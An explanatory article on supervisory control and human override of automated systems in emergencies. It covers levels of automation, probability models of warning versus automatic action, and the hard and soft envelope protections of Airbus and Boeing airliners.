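# Human override and supervisory control of automated systems in emergencies

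## What it means to supervise and override an automated system

Airliners, power stations and some medical devices run mostly under automatic control, while a person sets the goals, monitors the machine and steps in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person's commands and the machine's actions nearly always agree. In an emergency they can conflict, or the person may give no command at all, and then either the human or the machine has to override the other, meaning that its command prevails. Whichever of them decides what the system does when they disagree has final authority, and designers settle most questions of authority years before an emergency.

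If the pilot of an Airbus A320 sees rising ground ahead and pulls the stick fully back, the nose comes up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, increases. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A320 is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and these computers keep the angle of attack from passing a set limit, however hard the pilot pulls. According to *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA guide for cockpit designers, the pilot can get past such limits only by switching off parts of the flight control system or by flying below the values at which the limits cut out.

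The computers' limit is probably correct, since a stalled aircraft will not clear the hill. But if a sensor gives a false angle of attack, or the aircraft has suffered damage that its designers never considered, the same limit may stop a competent pilot from saving it. When should the machine be able to overrule the pilot, and when should it act for a pilot who does nothing?

### The supervisor's job

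The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing people. In a report of a US National Research Council workshop, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop itself. It reads its sensors, acts, reads the result and acts again, with only blanket authorisation from the human.

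Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the human's remaining work into five tasks. The supervisor plans what the computer should do, instructs it, monitors it (making small adjustments), intervenes when the automatic controller has to be bypassed, and learns from the experience in order to plan better. The supervisor monitors and adjusts almost continuously, but uses lessons from experience to revise plans only over long intervals.

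The workshop's simplest example of intervention is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button as the doors begin to close. The override works because the operator can see the passenger, knows what the doors are about to do, and has a working button and time to press it. An emergency in a complex system can remove any of these conditions. A supervisor of such a system cannot follow everything in it at once. Whether the supervisor steps in depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

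By 1984, designers had automated the first response to some emergencies. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how electronic triggers in a nuclear power plant start the main safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection, when conditions become extremely abnormal. The operators then take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely themselves.

### How a machine prevails, and over what

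In machine-initiated takeover, a machine takes control automatically, without human approval. Examples are coolant injection that starts when the human has done nothing and a car that brakes because its driver has not. In the case of the pull on the A320's stick, the computers instead block part of a command that the human has given. A machine can also counter a command by adding an opposing force or control movement.

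An automated system can limit a pilot's command or make a control input of its own, and the two can look alike to the pilot. If the system limits a command by mistake, the aircraft responds less than the pilot wanted. A mistaken input may instead send the aircraft somewhere nobody intended, and the pilot then has to identify the source of the input and overcome it.

Each kind of automatic intervention addresses a particular human failure. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) gives two examples from driving. If the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does not brake, the system can supply the missing action by braking automatically. If the driver begins to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind, the system can counter the wrong action by blocking or resisting the steering wheel. People fail in these ways because they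 do not notice something, misread what it means or do not foresee its consequences. They can also understand the situation and still run out of time, in which case a warning does little to help because they need time to take it in and respond.

An automated system has to assess the person as well as the danger, and in a car this is easier for braking than for lane changes. The car can detect quite reliably whether the driver is pressing the brake, but to stop a lane change early it has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from how often they glance at the side mirror.

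Machines can fail in two ways. One is by missing a danger and not acting in an emergency when they should. People come to rely on a device that usually works, so a miss can leave them worse off than if they had no machine. Billings cites two airliner accidents, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, in which the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not sound.

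The other is the false danger, which causes a nuisance activation, meaning the system intervenes when it doesn't need to. Billings gives an early example. Some aircraft of the 1940s were very hard to control if an engine failed on take-off, so engineers fitted devices that sensed a loss of thrust and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow to cut drag. Once the pilot had armed them, the devices acted without warning. They gave critical help when they worked properly, but several accidents followed when they shut down engines that were running normally.

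With a given set of sensors, a designer who wants fewer missed dangers has to accept more false alarms. Probability models of takeover express this trade-off in equations. Inagaki and Sheridan remark that engineers are conservative by nature and tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

### Hard and soft limits

When a system detects a danger that does not exist, the harm depends largely on whether the human can override the system. The human cannot exceed a hard limit, however strong the input. A soft limit warns or resists but gives way to a stronger or deliberate input. In the lane-change case, a hard limit ignores the steering wheel for a while, whereas a soft limit stiffens the wheel but still lets a driver who is sure turn it. If the faster car does not exist, the hard limit needlessly blocks the manoeuvre, while the soft limit only makes it take more effort. If the car is real,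 the hard limit prevents the collision, but the soft limit does so only if the driver responds to the resistance by staying in the lane.

Fighter designers disagreed over the same choice. According to Billings, the American F-16 has hard limits that preserve its handling up to the edge of a closely defined flight envelope, the range of speed, angle, bank and load within which an aircraft can be flown safely. The Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let pilots go further, but the handling gets progressively worse as they do. The chief test pilot of Mikoyan, which built the MiG-29, conceded that an air force would not necessarily prefer this approach, but argued that it lets pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative.

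A soft limit is useful only if the operator can override it easily. Piper once fitted its Arrow light aircraft with a device that lowered the landing gear automatically when it sensed low power and low airspeed. The device worked well, but a pilot flying slowly on purpose had to keep pressing a bypass switch to hold the gear up, and sometimes needed both hands for the other controls.

Billings thought that hard limits put the designer, rather than the pilot, in ultimate command. But he admitted that emergencies that require a pilot to exceed them are so rare that data can hardly settle the dispute.

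### The ten-level scale

The best-known ranking of these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the ranking in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Its ten levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Does it need human consent to act? |
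|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | Yes |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Yes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Yes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Yes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Yes |
| **6** | **Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts** | **No: consent stops being required here** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | No |
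| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | No |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | No |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the human | No |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in an emergency. If the pilot is unconscious, a level 5 machine does nothing, while a level 6 machine acts. Billings makes the same distinction between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation waits for approval before each new phase of the flight. The A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation continues unless the pilot objects.

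Consent and veto can both give people less control than they appear to. Billings worried that pilots would come to approve actions by habit. Vetoing a machine's decision also takes courage. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, asked whether doctors should be able to override a machine's diagnosis and said, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong."

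The scale also fits some cases badly. It ranks machines that choose an action and carry it out, but the A320's angle-of-attack limit does not choose where the aircraft goes. The pilot flies, and the limit reduces the effect of the pilot's command only at one boundary. The arrangement resembles level 10 at that boundary and a much lower level everywhere else, so a single number for a whole aircraft means little. Much the same is true of surgical robots, which have their own autonomy scale.

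### Billings's principle and Bainbridge's objection

Billings made the classic case for leaving final authority with the human, arguing that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. To command, the pilot must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation, which must therefore behave predictably. Dekker restates the argument as an ethical one in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, a 2014 article on air traffic management, saying that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Ito used the phrase "moral crumple zone" in a talk to describe the opposite arrangement, in which a driver with no realistic chance of paying attention still takes the blame for what the car does.

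Billings also made the practical argument that aircraft fail in ways nobody predicted, and people can reason by analogy about situations they have never met. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that the variability in human performance that designers try to suppress is an asset their own solutions depend on. Billings was comparing people with the computers of 1991. His practical argument has weakened as computers have improved, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it.

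That argument shows that responsibility without authority is unfair, but it doesn't address the case where a person has full authority and no time to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that when the time available was too short for any human to decide and act, it makes little sense to blame the operator merely for being formally in charge. One could also satisfy the principle by taking some of the responsibility off the pilot when the machine takes the authority. And Billings allowed that automation must do tasks that are too time-critical for people to perform effectively.

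The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and people are in a poor position to do either.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

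Taking over is harder still. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a novice. The operator also does not know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm gets no such preparation, and the process is probably behaving abnormally, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

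None of this measures how often pilots or clinicians fail, and a flight deck offers more to do than a vigilance test. But the mechanism is plausible, and it bears directly on Billings's principle because automation may make the person who holds authority less able to use it. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process. For slower failures, the paper recommends regular practice, by hand or in a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they so rarely require human intervention.

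### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Probability models quantify the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, but their results depend on error rates that are often unknown. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the machine's errors about the situation are independent of its errors about the driver, but a single faulty sensor could cause both.

Design records, such as manuals and certification documents, establish what a system will do and what its makers intended, but they cannot show whether the system helps.

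Experiments can compare a hard limit with a soft one under the same conditions, but participants usually know that an emergency is coming and that nobody will die. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that simplified laboratory tasks may leave out the conditions that matter most. In the driving-simulator tests Inagaki and Sheridan describe, the computer never made a mistake, so the tests could not show how drivers cope when it reacts to a danger that isn't there.

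Accident investigations reconstruct real conflicts between people and machines, sometimes second by second. They are a biased sample, because flights that automation saved are rarely investigated as thoroughly. Fleet statistics include the uneventful flights, but newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides their automation. Billings reported that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen over the ten years that highly automated two-pilot airliners had been flying, but could not say how much of that was due to the automation.

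Clinical studies measure what happens to actual patients, often against a comparison group. Most are too small to detect a rare and dangerous malfunction, and the staff in a trial may watch a device more closely than staff on a busy ward would.

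## Probability models of when a machine should act without consent

Inagaki and Sheridan use equations to compare warning the driver with acting without the driver's consent in their two driving cases, the failure to brake and the unsafe lane change.

### When the driver does nothing

In the braking case, the traffic is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either braking (A, for action) or not (NA, for no action). The computer classifies both from its sensor data. Quotation marks show its classifications, so "U" means the computer has classified the traffic as unsafe, rightly or wrongly. P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies unsafe traffic as unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it classifies safe traffic as unsafe. The computer checks the driver only after classifying the traffic as unsafe, and it steps in only if it then finds that the driver isn't braking.

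Suppose the car ahead has slowed sharply and the driver has not reacted. If the system can only warn, the chance of preventing an accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts|warning).

The computer must recognise the danger and recognise that the driver isn't braking, and the driver must then respond effectively. If the system applies the brakes itself, the last factor disappears:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

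If, say, the computer gets each judgement right 99% of the time and drivers heed 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 78% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 98%. Whatever the exact figures, braking does better unless drivers heed every warning, because the probability that a warning prevents an accident is the probability that braking would prevent it multiplied by the probability that the driver heeds the warning. This result depends on Inagaki and Sheridan's assumption that the automatic brakes always work when the computer triggers them and that braking then avoids the collision.

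When traffic is safe and the driver is not braking, the computer steps in by mistake with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). The probability is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but a false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while false emergency braking may get the car hit from behind.

Giving warnings and automatic braking the same false-alarm rate is probably unfair to automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer can reduce false alarms by collecting data for longer before it decides. A late warning leaves the driver too little time to react, but automatic brakes don't depend on the driver's reaction time, so an automatic braking system can wait longer to collect more data.

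### When the driver does the wrong thing

For lane changes, the computer makes the checks in reverse order. It first detects that the driver is about to change lanes (now the meaning of A), then checks whether the adjacent lane is safe to enter. Let D be P("A"|A) × P("U"|U), the chance that it correctly detects both an intended lane change and an unsafe lane. Let F be P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), the chance that it correctly detects an intended lane change but classifies a safe lane as unsafe.

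| | Warning | Soft limit (stiffer wheel) | Hard limit (steering input ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing an accident if the lane change is unsafe | D × chance that the driver heeds the warning | D × chance that the driver gives way to the resistance | D |
| Chance of interfering if the lane change is safe | F | F | F |
| Effect of interfering by mistake | Annoyance | The driver must push harder | The driver cannot change lanes |

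The hard limit prevents the most accidents, again because its formula has no factor for the driver's response. All three interfere with safe lane changes equally often, but only the hard limit cannot be overridden by the driver when it does. Blocking a safe lane change usually does little harm, but it could do a great deal if the driver was swerving to avoid something ahead. The model has no state for that case because it classifies lane changes only as safe or unsafe.

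The computer may also wrongly infer that a driver wants to change lanes. A physical limit can then be less of a nuisance than a warning, because the driver can hear a false buzzer but may never notice that the wheel has stiffened if they aren't turning it.

### Rare dangers and the cost of false interventions

These equations give the chance of each outcome when a danger is present and when it is absent, but they leave out how often dangers occur. If dangers are rare enough, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem. The following example uses invented numbers and goes beyond Inagaki and Sheridan's paper.

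Suppose danger occurs once in 100,000 decision moments, the computer detects 99% of dangers, and it raises a false alarm in one safe moment in 10,000. Assume also that the human is doing nothing and that the computer always knows this. In ten million decision moments, there are then 100 dangers, and the computer detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms in the safe moments, so only about 9% of its activations are correct.

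Acting without consent can still be worthwhile. If an accident costs 1,000 units, a false warning costs nothing, and people heed 80% of warnings, then warnings prevent about 79 accidents and automatic action prevents 99. Preventing the 20 extra accidents saves about 20,000 units, but the machine also makes 1,000 false interventions. Acting is therefore better than warning only if a false intervention costs less than about 20 units, or 2% of the cost of an accident. Needless braking on an empty road probably costs less than that, but shutting down a healthy engine on take-off, as the propeller-feathering devices of the 1940s sometimes did, probably costs more.

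In general, acting is better than warning if the cost of a false intervention is below

[P(danger) × P(detection) × P(human ignores warning) × cost of accident] ÷ [P(no danger) × P(false alarm)].

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Share of activations that are correct | Highest cost at which acting still beats warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | About 20 |
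| Danger is ten times rarer | 1% | About 2 |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 50% | About 200 |
| People heed 95% of warnings | 9% | About 5 |
| The human cannot respond at all | 9% | About 100 |

If the pilot is unconscious, the case for acting without consent is five times stronger than in the original example, but cutting false alarms tenfold strengthens it more.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a similar expected-value test for choosing between a human and a machine to detect failures. The test requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. These numbers are hard to get in practice. If a system raises one false alarm per 100,000 safe moments, an engineer would have to observe about a million such moments to see even ten false alarms, under conditions similar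 to those in which people will use the system.

### Authority that shifts with the time left

The models so far leave out time, except as one reason why people may not heed a warning. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) had already included the dynamics of the process in an analysis of supervisory control, as well as operators who distrust warnings or misunderstand the situation. He concludes that responsibility should move between human and computer as the situation changes, and that designers should not insist on human control at all times.

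The clearest application is the rejected take-off. Each take-off has a decision speed called V1. The standard rule is to stop if an engine fails below V1, and to continue and make an emergency landing if it fails at V1 or above. Near V1, the pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, judge whether it is right, decide and begin braking. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 150 metres of runway in two seconds.

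In *Situation-adaptive autonomy for time-critical takeoff decisions* (2000), Inagaki models these risks and proves, within the model, that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. A 2005 lecture, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, sets out how authority should shift:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has really failed.
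- At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances.

The shift occurs because a pilot far below V1 has time to work out what an ambiguous alert means, but close to V1 the same delay may use up the runway needed to stop. Giving the computer authority there can be justified even if it is no better than the pilot at judging engine problems, provided that it decides in time and isn't wrong too often.

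Inagaki also argues that the usual warning display contributes to the problem. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should stop if the aircraft has not reached V1 and continue if it has, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. A display that showed the pilot which to do would remove that step.

Inagaki argues that automation may take a life-saving action without an order at the time if the operator consented to such actions beforehand. For these cases, Inagaki adds a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale, at which the computer tells the human what it will do and does it without waiting for a veto. Prior consent partly answers the objection about authority, but a pilot who approved the system in general has not judged the particular emergency.

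The same problem arises when a machine needs to hand control back. At level 3 of the car industry's SAE scale of driving automation, the car drives itself but may request that the driver take over. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) derives the best design for this request and proves that a car using it no longer fits level 3. *SAE J3016 の自動運転レベル定義の不備を解消するには* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese article on how to repair the scale, describes the missing level as one at which the car keeps control if the driver does not respond. The 2014 edition of the scale had defined level 4 this way.

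### Where the assumptions fail

Multiplying the computer's error rates is valid only if the errors are independent. If a driver is staying in lane and the next lane is clear, the computer will interfere only if it is wrong about both. If each error occurs once in 1,000 moments and the errors are independent, they coincide once in a million moments, and Inagaki and Sheridan call such double errors negligible. But if a single fault always causes both errors, they coincide once in 1,000 moments. Common-cause failures of this general kind have happened in airline service, so a designer can't simply assume the smaller figure.

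The human's errors may also overlap with the machine's, for instance if the pilot's display and the takeover computer use the same sensor. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat a machine's information as independent of their own when much of it is the same. A person who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something, so handing the decision entirely to the machine would never be best. When people make this mistake, however, a sufficiently capable machine does better alone than either the unaided person or the person with its advice. If the overlap is severe, the machine only has to be more capable than the person for this to be true. A warning system that leaves the decision to the human therefore makes most sense when the human knows something the machine doesn't.

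Like sensor reliability, base rates vary with conditions. A value that is right for a whole fleet may be far too low for an aircraft in a storm. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a paper on people supervising AI coding agents, tests whether earlier incidents improve forecasts of later errors. If they do, a supervisor should use a higher base rate after the first error.

Human behaviour can also change once the machine is in service. The worked example optimistically assumed that people heeded 80% of warnings, even with ten false alarms for every real one. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of drivers' decisions to take over from automated cars, one participant said that continuous beeping "made them indifferent to the intervention". This is only one interview remark, but the effect is plausible. If false alarms cut the share of heeded warnings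 to 50%, the highest acceptable cost of a false intervention rises from 20 to about 50. A poor detector therefore makes automatic action look better by comparison, because people heed fewer of its warnings.

People may also take less care because they expect the machine to save them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour of the Driver?*, reports that this worry led to a weaker form of automatic emergency braking in Japan that reduces the damage of a collision instead of avoiding it. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on such a system, because it works for only a few seconds. Relying on it would free no useful time, and a driver who saw it fail would have no time to correct it.

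That argument covers only the seconds of the emergency. A driver could also pay less attention during the whole trip and so get into more emergencies. In the worked example, however, about 21 of every 100 dangers end in an accident with warnings, compared with one in 100 with automatic action. If the automatic system's detection rate stayed the same, carelessness would have to make dangers about 20 times as common before automatic action led to more accidents than warnings.

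### Optimised takeover rules

More recent work calculates the takeover rule by computer. *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management* (Balachandran and Atkins, 2017) does this for take-off. A Markov decision process lists the states a system can be in, the probability of moving from each state to the others under each action, and a score for each combination of state and action. For each state, an algorithm finds the action with the highest expected total score. The paper's model has 76,800 states, which combine features such as speed, runway position, pitch, engine health and who is in control. In each state, the system either leaves control where it is or switches it between the pilot and an automatic safety controller. The system loses points for running off the runway, striking the tail or switching control needlessly.

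Balachandran and Atkins applied the rule to an Emirates Airbus A340 that took off from Melbourne in March 2009. The crew had entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, so the aircraft used too little thrust, ran past the end of the runway and struck its tail before getting airborne. In the simulation, the system overrode the pilot when the aircraft was going too slowly for the length of runway it had used, and stopped the aircraft safely. No engine had failed, so the engine-failure rule would not have helped. But the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds depends on weight, and a real system would have to find it without relying on the weight the crew entered.

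Balachandran and Atkins tuned the scores by hand to favour the pilot, so the scores also reflect a judgement about authority. In one version, a large penalty on automatic control made the system correct an excessive nose-up angle and then immediately return control to the pilot while the tail was still at risk. They fixed this by capping the probability of a tail strike at zero, which made the system keep control until the risk had passed. Their simulations assumed that all sensors worked and that the pilot was more likely than the safety controller to enter an unsafe state. They acknowledge that an instrument fault could make the safety controller ineffective.

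A newer model, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), treats the human and the machine as a team minimising a shared cost, and lets the human try to take control at any time. Suppose human control would reduce the expected future cost by G, an attempt to take over adds h to the cost through attention and transition risk, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. The attempt is worth making if p × G is at least h. If h is 10, G must be at least about 11 when the chance of success is 90%, and at least 50 when it is 20%. When G is large enough, the best policy is for the machine to cooperate in the handover, which then always succeeds.

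In a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), p instead stands for how likely the human is to use the power to override. This makes the threshold hard to interpret as advice, because the less likely a tired supervisor is to intervene, the more there must be to gain before an unassisted override counts as optimal. The method achieved a lower cost than permanent human or permanent machine control in a simulated task of holding a drone's altitude, but Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated p to real operators. Under their rules, a pilot who faints at the controls would keep final authority, because the machine can take over from the human only if the human agrees.

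## How airliners limit what pilots can command

In older airliners such as the Airbus A300, rods, cables and pulleys carry the pilot's commands to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces this machinery with electrical signals. Concorde had a simple form of it, in which the surfaces moved in direct proportion to the stick. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes how Airbus went further with the A320 in 1988. Its computers interpret pulling the stick back as a request for more lift, and moving it sideways as a request for a rate of roll. They then work out which surfaces to move and how far. When the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft holds its flight path.

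The computers on an Airbus work out how to meet a pilot's request, so they can keep the aircraft inside the flight envelope by meeting only part of that request. The rules that turn stick movements into surface movements are called a control law. Unless several systems have failed, an Airbus flies in normal law, which has five limits.

### The five limits of normal law

Albright (2015) reproduces the limits from Airbus's 2005 training manual for the A330 and A340. One of them is on the load factor, the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, which people on board feel as g. To protect the structure, the computers keep the load factor between -1 and +2.5 g when the slats and flaps are retracted, and between 0 and +2 g when they are extended.

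The pitch limits are 30 degrees nose-up, falling to 25 at low speed, and 15 degrees nose-down. The computers start to slow the rotation 5 degrees before the limit so that the aircraft stops there. Airbus reasons that even the most extreme emergency does not require a steeper attitude.

Airliners seldom bank more than 30 degrees. Normal law stops them at 67 degrees, because a level turn at that angle takes about 2.5 g. To stay beyond 33 degrees, the pilot has to hold the stick over. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees.

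Above the maximum operating speed, overspeed protection adds a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's command. It also weakens the effect of forward stick, which falls to zero about 16 knots above the limit. A pilot who holds the stick fully forward in a dive will still go well past the maximum operating speed, but should not reach the higher speed at which air loads could make the aircraft hard to control.

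The fifth limit, on angle of attack, prevents a stall. At low speeds, a hard pull reaches this limit before the load-factor limit, because the most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the airspeed. At 1.3 times its stalling speed, an aircraft can pull at most about 1.7 g before it stalls, and it has to fly at about 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach the load-factor limit of 2.5 g. Above that speed, the load-factor limit stops the pull even though the wing could produce more lift. Much of the dispute over Airbus's design is about whether pilots should be able to use that extra lift.

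### One full pull on the stick

Suppose an A330 is descending quickly towards a mountain when the terrain warning sounds. The pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there, but forgets the thrust levers.

1. The computers raise the load factor to 2.5 g and hold it there. The nose comes up, and the aircraft begins to climb and lose speed.
2. As the speed falls, the wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. At a threshold that Airbus calls alpha prot, the computers stop trimming the aircraft automatically, retract the speed brakes if they are out and cut the bank limit to 45 degrees. The stick now commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot let go, the aircraft would hold alpha prot and, with the engines at idle, gently descend.
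3. At a higher threshold, alpha floor, the engines go to full take-off thrust without any command from the pilot.
4. If the pilot keeps pulling, the angle of attack rises to alpha max, just short of the stall, and stays there. The aircraft climbs at a low, fairly steady speed, and the pilot can still make gentle turns.

Step 3 is the only step in which the aircraft adds something nobody requested, in this case thrust. For the A320, *A320 Flight Controls*, a copy of manual text on a pilots' forum, gives the alpha floor angle as 9.5 degrees with the slats and flaps retracted, and 13 to 15 degrees with them extended. Moving the stick back by more than 14 degrees also triggers the thrust once the angle-of-attack or pitch protection is active. The stick travels only 16 degrees, so a full pull brings in the thrust almost as soon as the aircraft reaches alpha prot. The function works only from lift-off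 until the aircraft is 100 feet above the ground before landing, and it depends on a working autothrust system.

Airbus sets these thresholds in flight tests. *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (Airbus, 2023) explains that test crews find the angle at which the aircraft stalls, then adjust alpha prot, alpha floor and alpha max so that a pilot can rely on the protection and still use as much of the aircraft's performance as possible. At high altitude, the limit is the angle at which buffeting becomes severe enough to deter the crew from increasing it further. *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (Airbus, 2023) explains that this angle falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) increases. The computers must therefore lower their thresholds as the aircraft speeds up.

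Airbus tells crews who suddenly need the best manoeuvrability to apply full back stick "without any limitation". But if they get a stall warning, they must start the stall recovery procedure immediately, because the aircraft may have switched to a control law without stall protection.

### When the computers give up their limits

Faulty computers or sensor data can cause a hard limit to act wrongly, so the computers check both themselves and their sensors. Each A320 flight control computer has two channels, one to command the control surfaces and one to monitor the commands. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Briere and colleagues describe how setting this threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. The A320 also has two types of flight control computer, with different processors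 and software from different teams, so that a single design fault is unlikely to disable them all.

Normal law needs data from at least two independent sources that agree. The aircraft has three units that measure its speed, altitude, angle of attack and motion, so it can lose one and still compare the other two. Airbus states that the protections remain after any single system failure, but that multiple failures can remove some or all of them. On the A330 and A340, some double failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, lead to alternate law. Most triple failures, such as the loss of all three sources of air data, lead to direct law, in which the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick.

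| Protection in normal law | In alternate law | In direct law |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Remains | Lost |
| Pitch attitude | Lost | Lost |
| Bank angle | Remains or is lost, depending on the failure | Lost |
| Overspeed | Warning only | Warning only |
| Angle of attack | Warning only | Warning only |

The system's fallback is to give the pilot more authority and less protection. This makes sense, because a computer with unreliable data may limit the pilot at the wrong moment. But the pilot gets the extra authority during an emergency that has already disabled several systems, and pulling the stick fully back, which is correct in normal law, can stall the aircraft in alternate law.

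Comparing sensors also detects a fault only when their readings disagree. If two of the three angle-of-attack probes freeze at the same angle, they agree with each other, and the working probe looks faulty. EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014), a directive from the European aviation regulator, warns that such a common-cause failure can activate the angle-of-attack protection in normal flight. False data from a single faulty unit can sometimes pass the checks too. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, describes how such data made the computers on a Qantas A330 pitch the aircraft down in 2008. It records that Airbus then changed how the A330's computers process angle of attack, adding checks on the consistency of all three values.

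### Stick pushers and Boeing's soft limits

Automatic stall prevention is older than fly-by-wire. Some aircraft with poor stall behaviour have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when it senses an approaching stall. If it activates by mistake, the pilot has to pull against it. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, notes that some early designs had no off switch, so crews had to hold the column back with great force. Later aircraft have one. On the Embraer EMB-145, a single button on the control yoke disables the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim. On the Canadair CRJ, the captain can switch off the pusher with a toggle by the knee.

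Boeing kept the traditional column and wheel in the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, and tried to make the aircraft feel like earlier Boeings. It also gave the 777 soft limits, which *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) calls "envelope protection" as opposed to "envelope limiting". If the pilot rolls the aircraft past a set bank angle, a motor pushes back on the wheel, but the pilot can overcome it by pushing harder. The column becomes much heavier when the aircraft flies too slowly or too fast, and the pilot cannot trim this force away because the computers do not accept a trim speed outside the normal range.

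The crew also gets warnings, including a stick shaker that vibrates the column when the aircraft is near a stall and a mark on the display that shows the highest safe pitch. But Rogers points out that a 777 pilot had no warning that the aircraft had reached 2.5 g except the rising force on the column.

The 777's computers compare their inputs much as Airbus's do. For example, they take the middle of three radio altitude values, which discards one wild reading. After enough failures, the system drops from normal to secondary mode, where the protections no longer work, or to direct mode, where the pilot's controls bypass the main flight computers. The crew can also choose direct mode at any time with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. The trade magazine Airways describes the same approach on the later 787 and 747-8, whose pilots can push through "soft stops" in an emergency.

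### The case for hard limits

Airbus's main argument for hard limits is that they let frightened pilots pull up fully at once. In a conventional airliner, a pilot escaping from terrain is supposed to raise the nose at about 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees, then hold it at the point where the stick shaker starts. Pulling too gently may fly the aircraft into the mountain, and pulling too hard may stall or break it. According to the Airbus training manual that Albright reproduces, pilots, who are not used to flying by g, tend to pull hesitantly at first and then aggressively. With hard limits, they can "react rapidly without hesitation", as Briere and colleagues put it.

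Some of the best support for this comes from Rogers, who takes the other side. He concedes that holding the stick-shaker angle is difficult while speed, thrust and trim forces are all changing. After comparison flights in an A330 and a 777, his committee recommended that airlines adopt Airbus's full-back-stick procedure. No US operator of these aircraft had been using it until then, because none thought it prudent. The protection could remove the hesitation only if airlines trusted it enough to teach pilots to pull the stick fully back.

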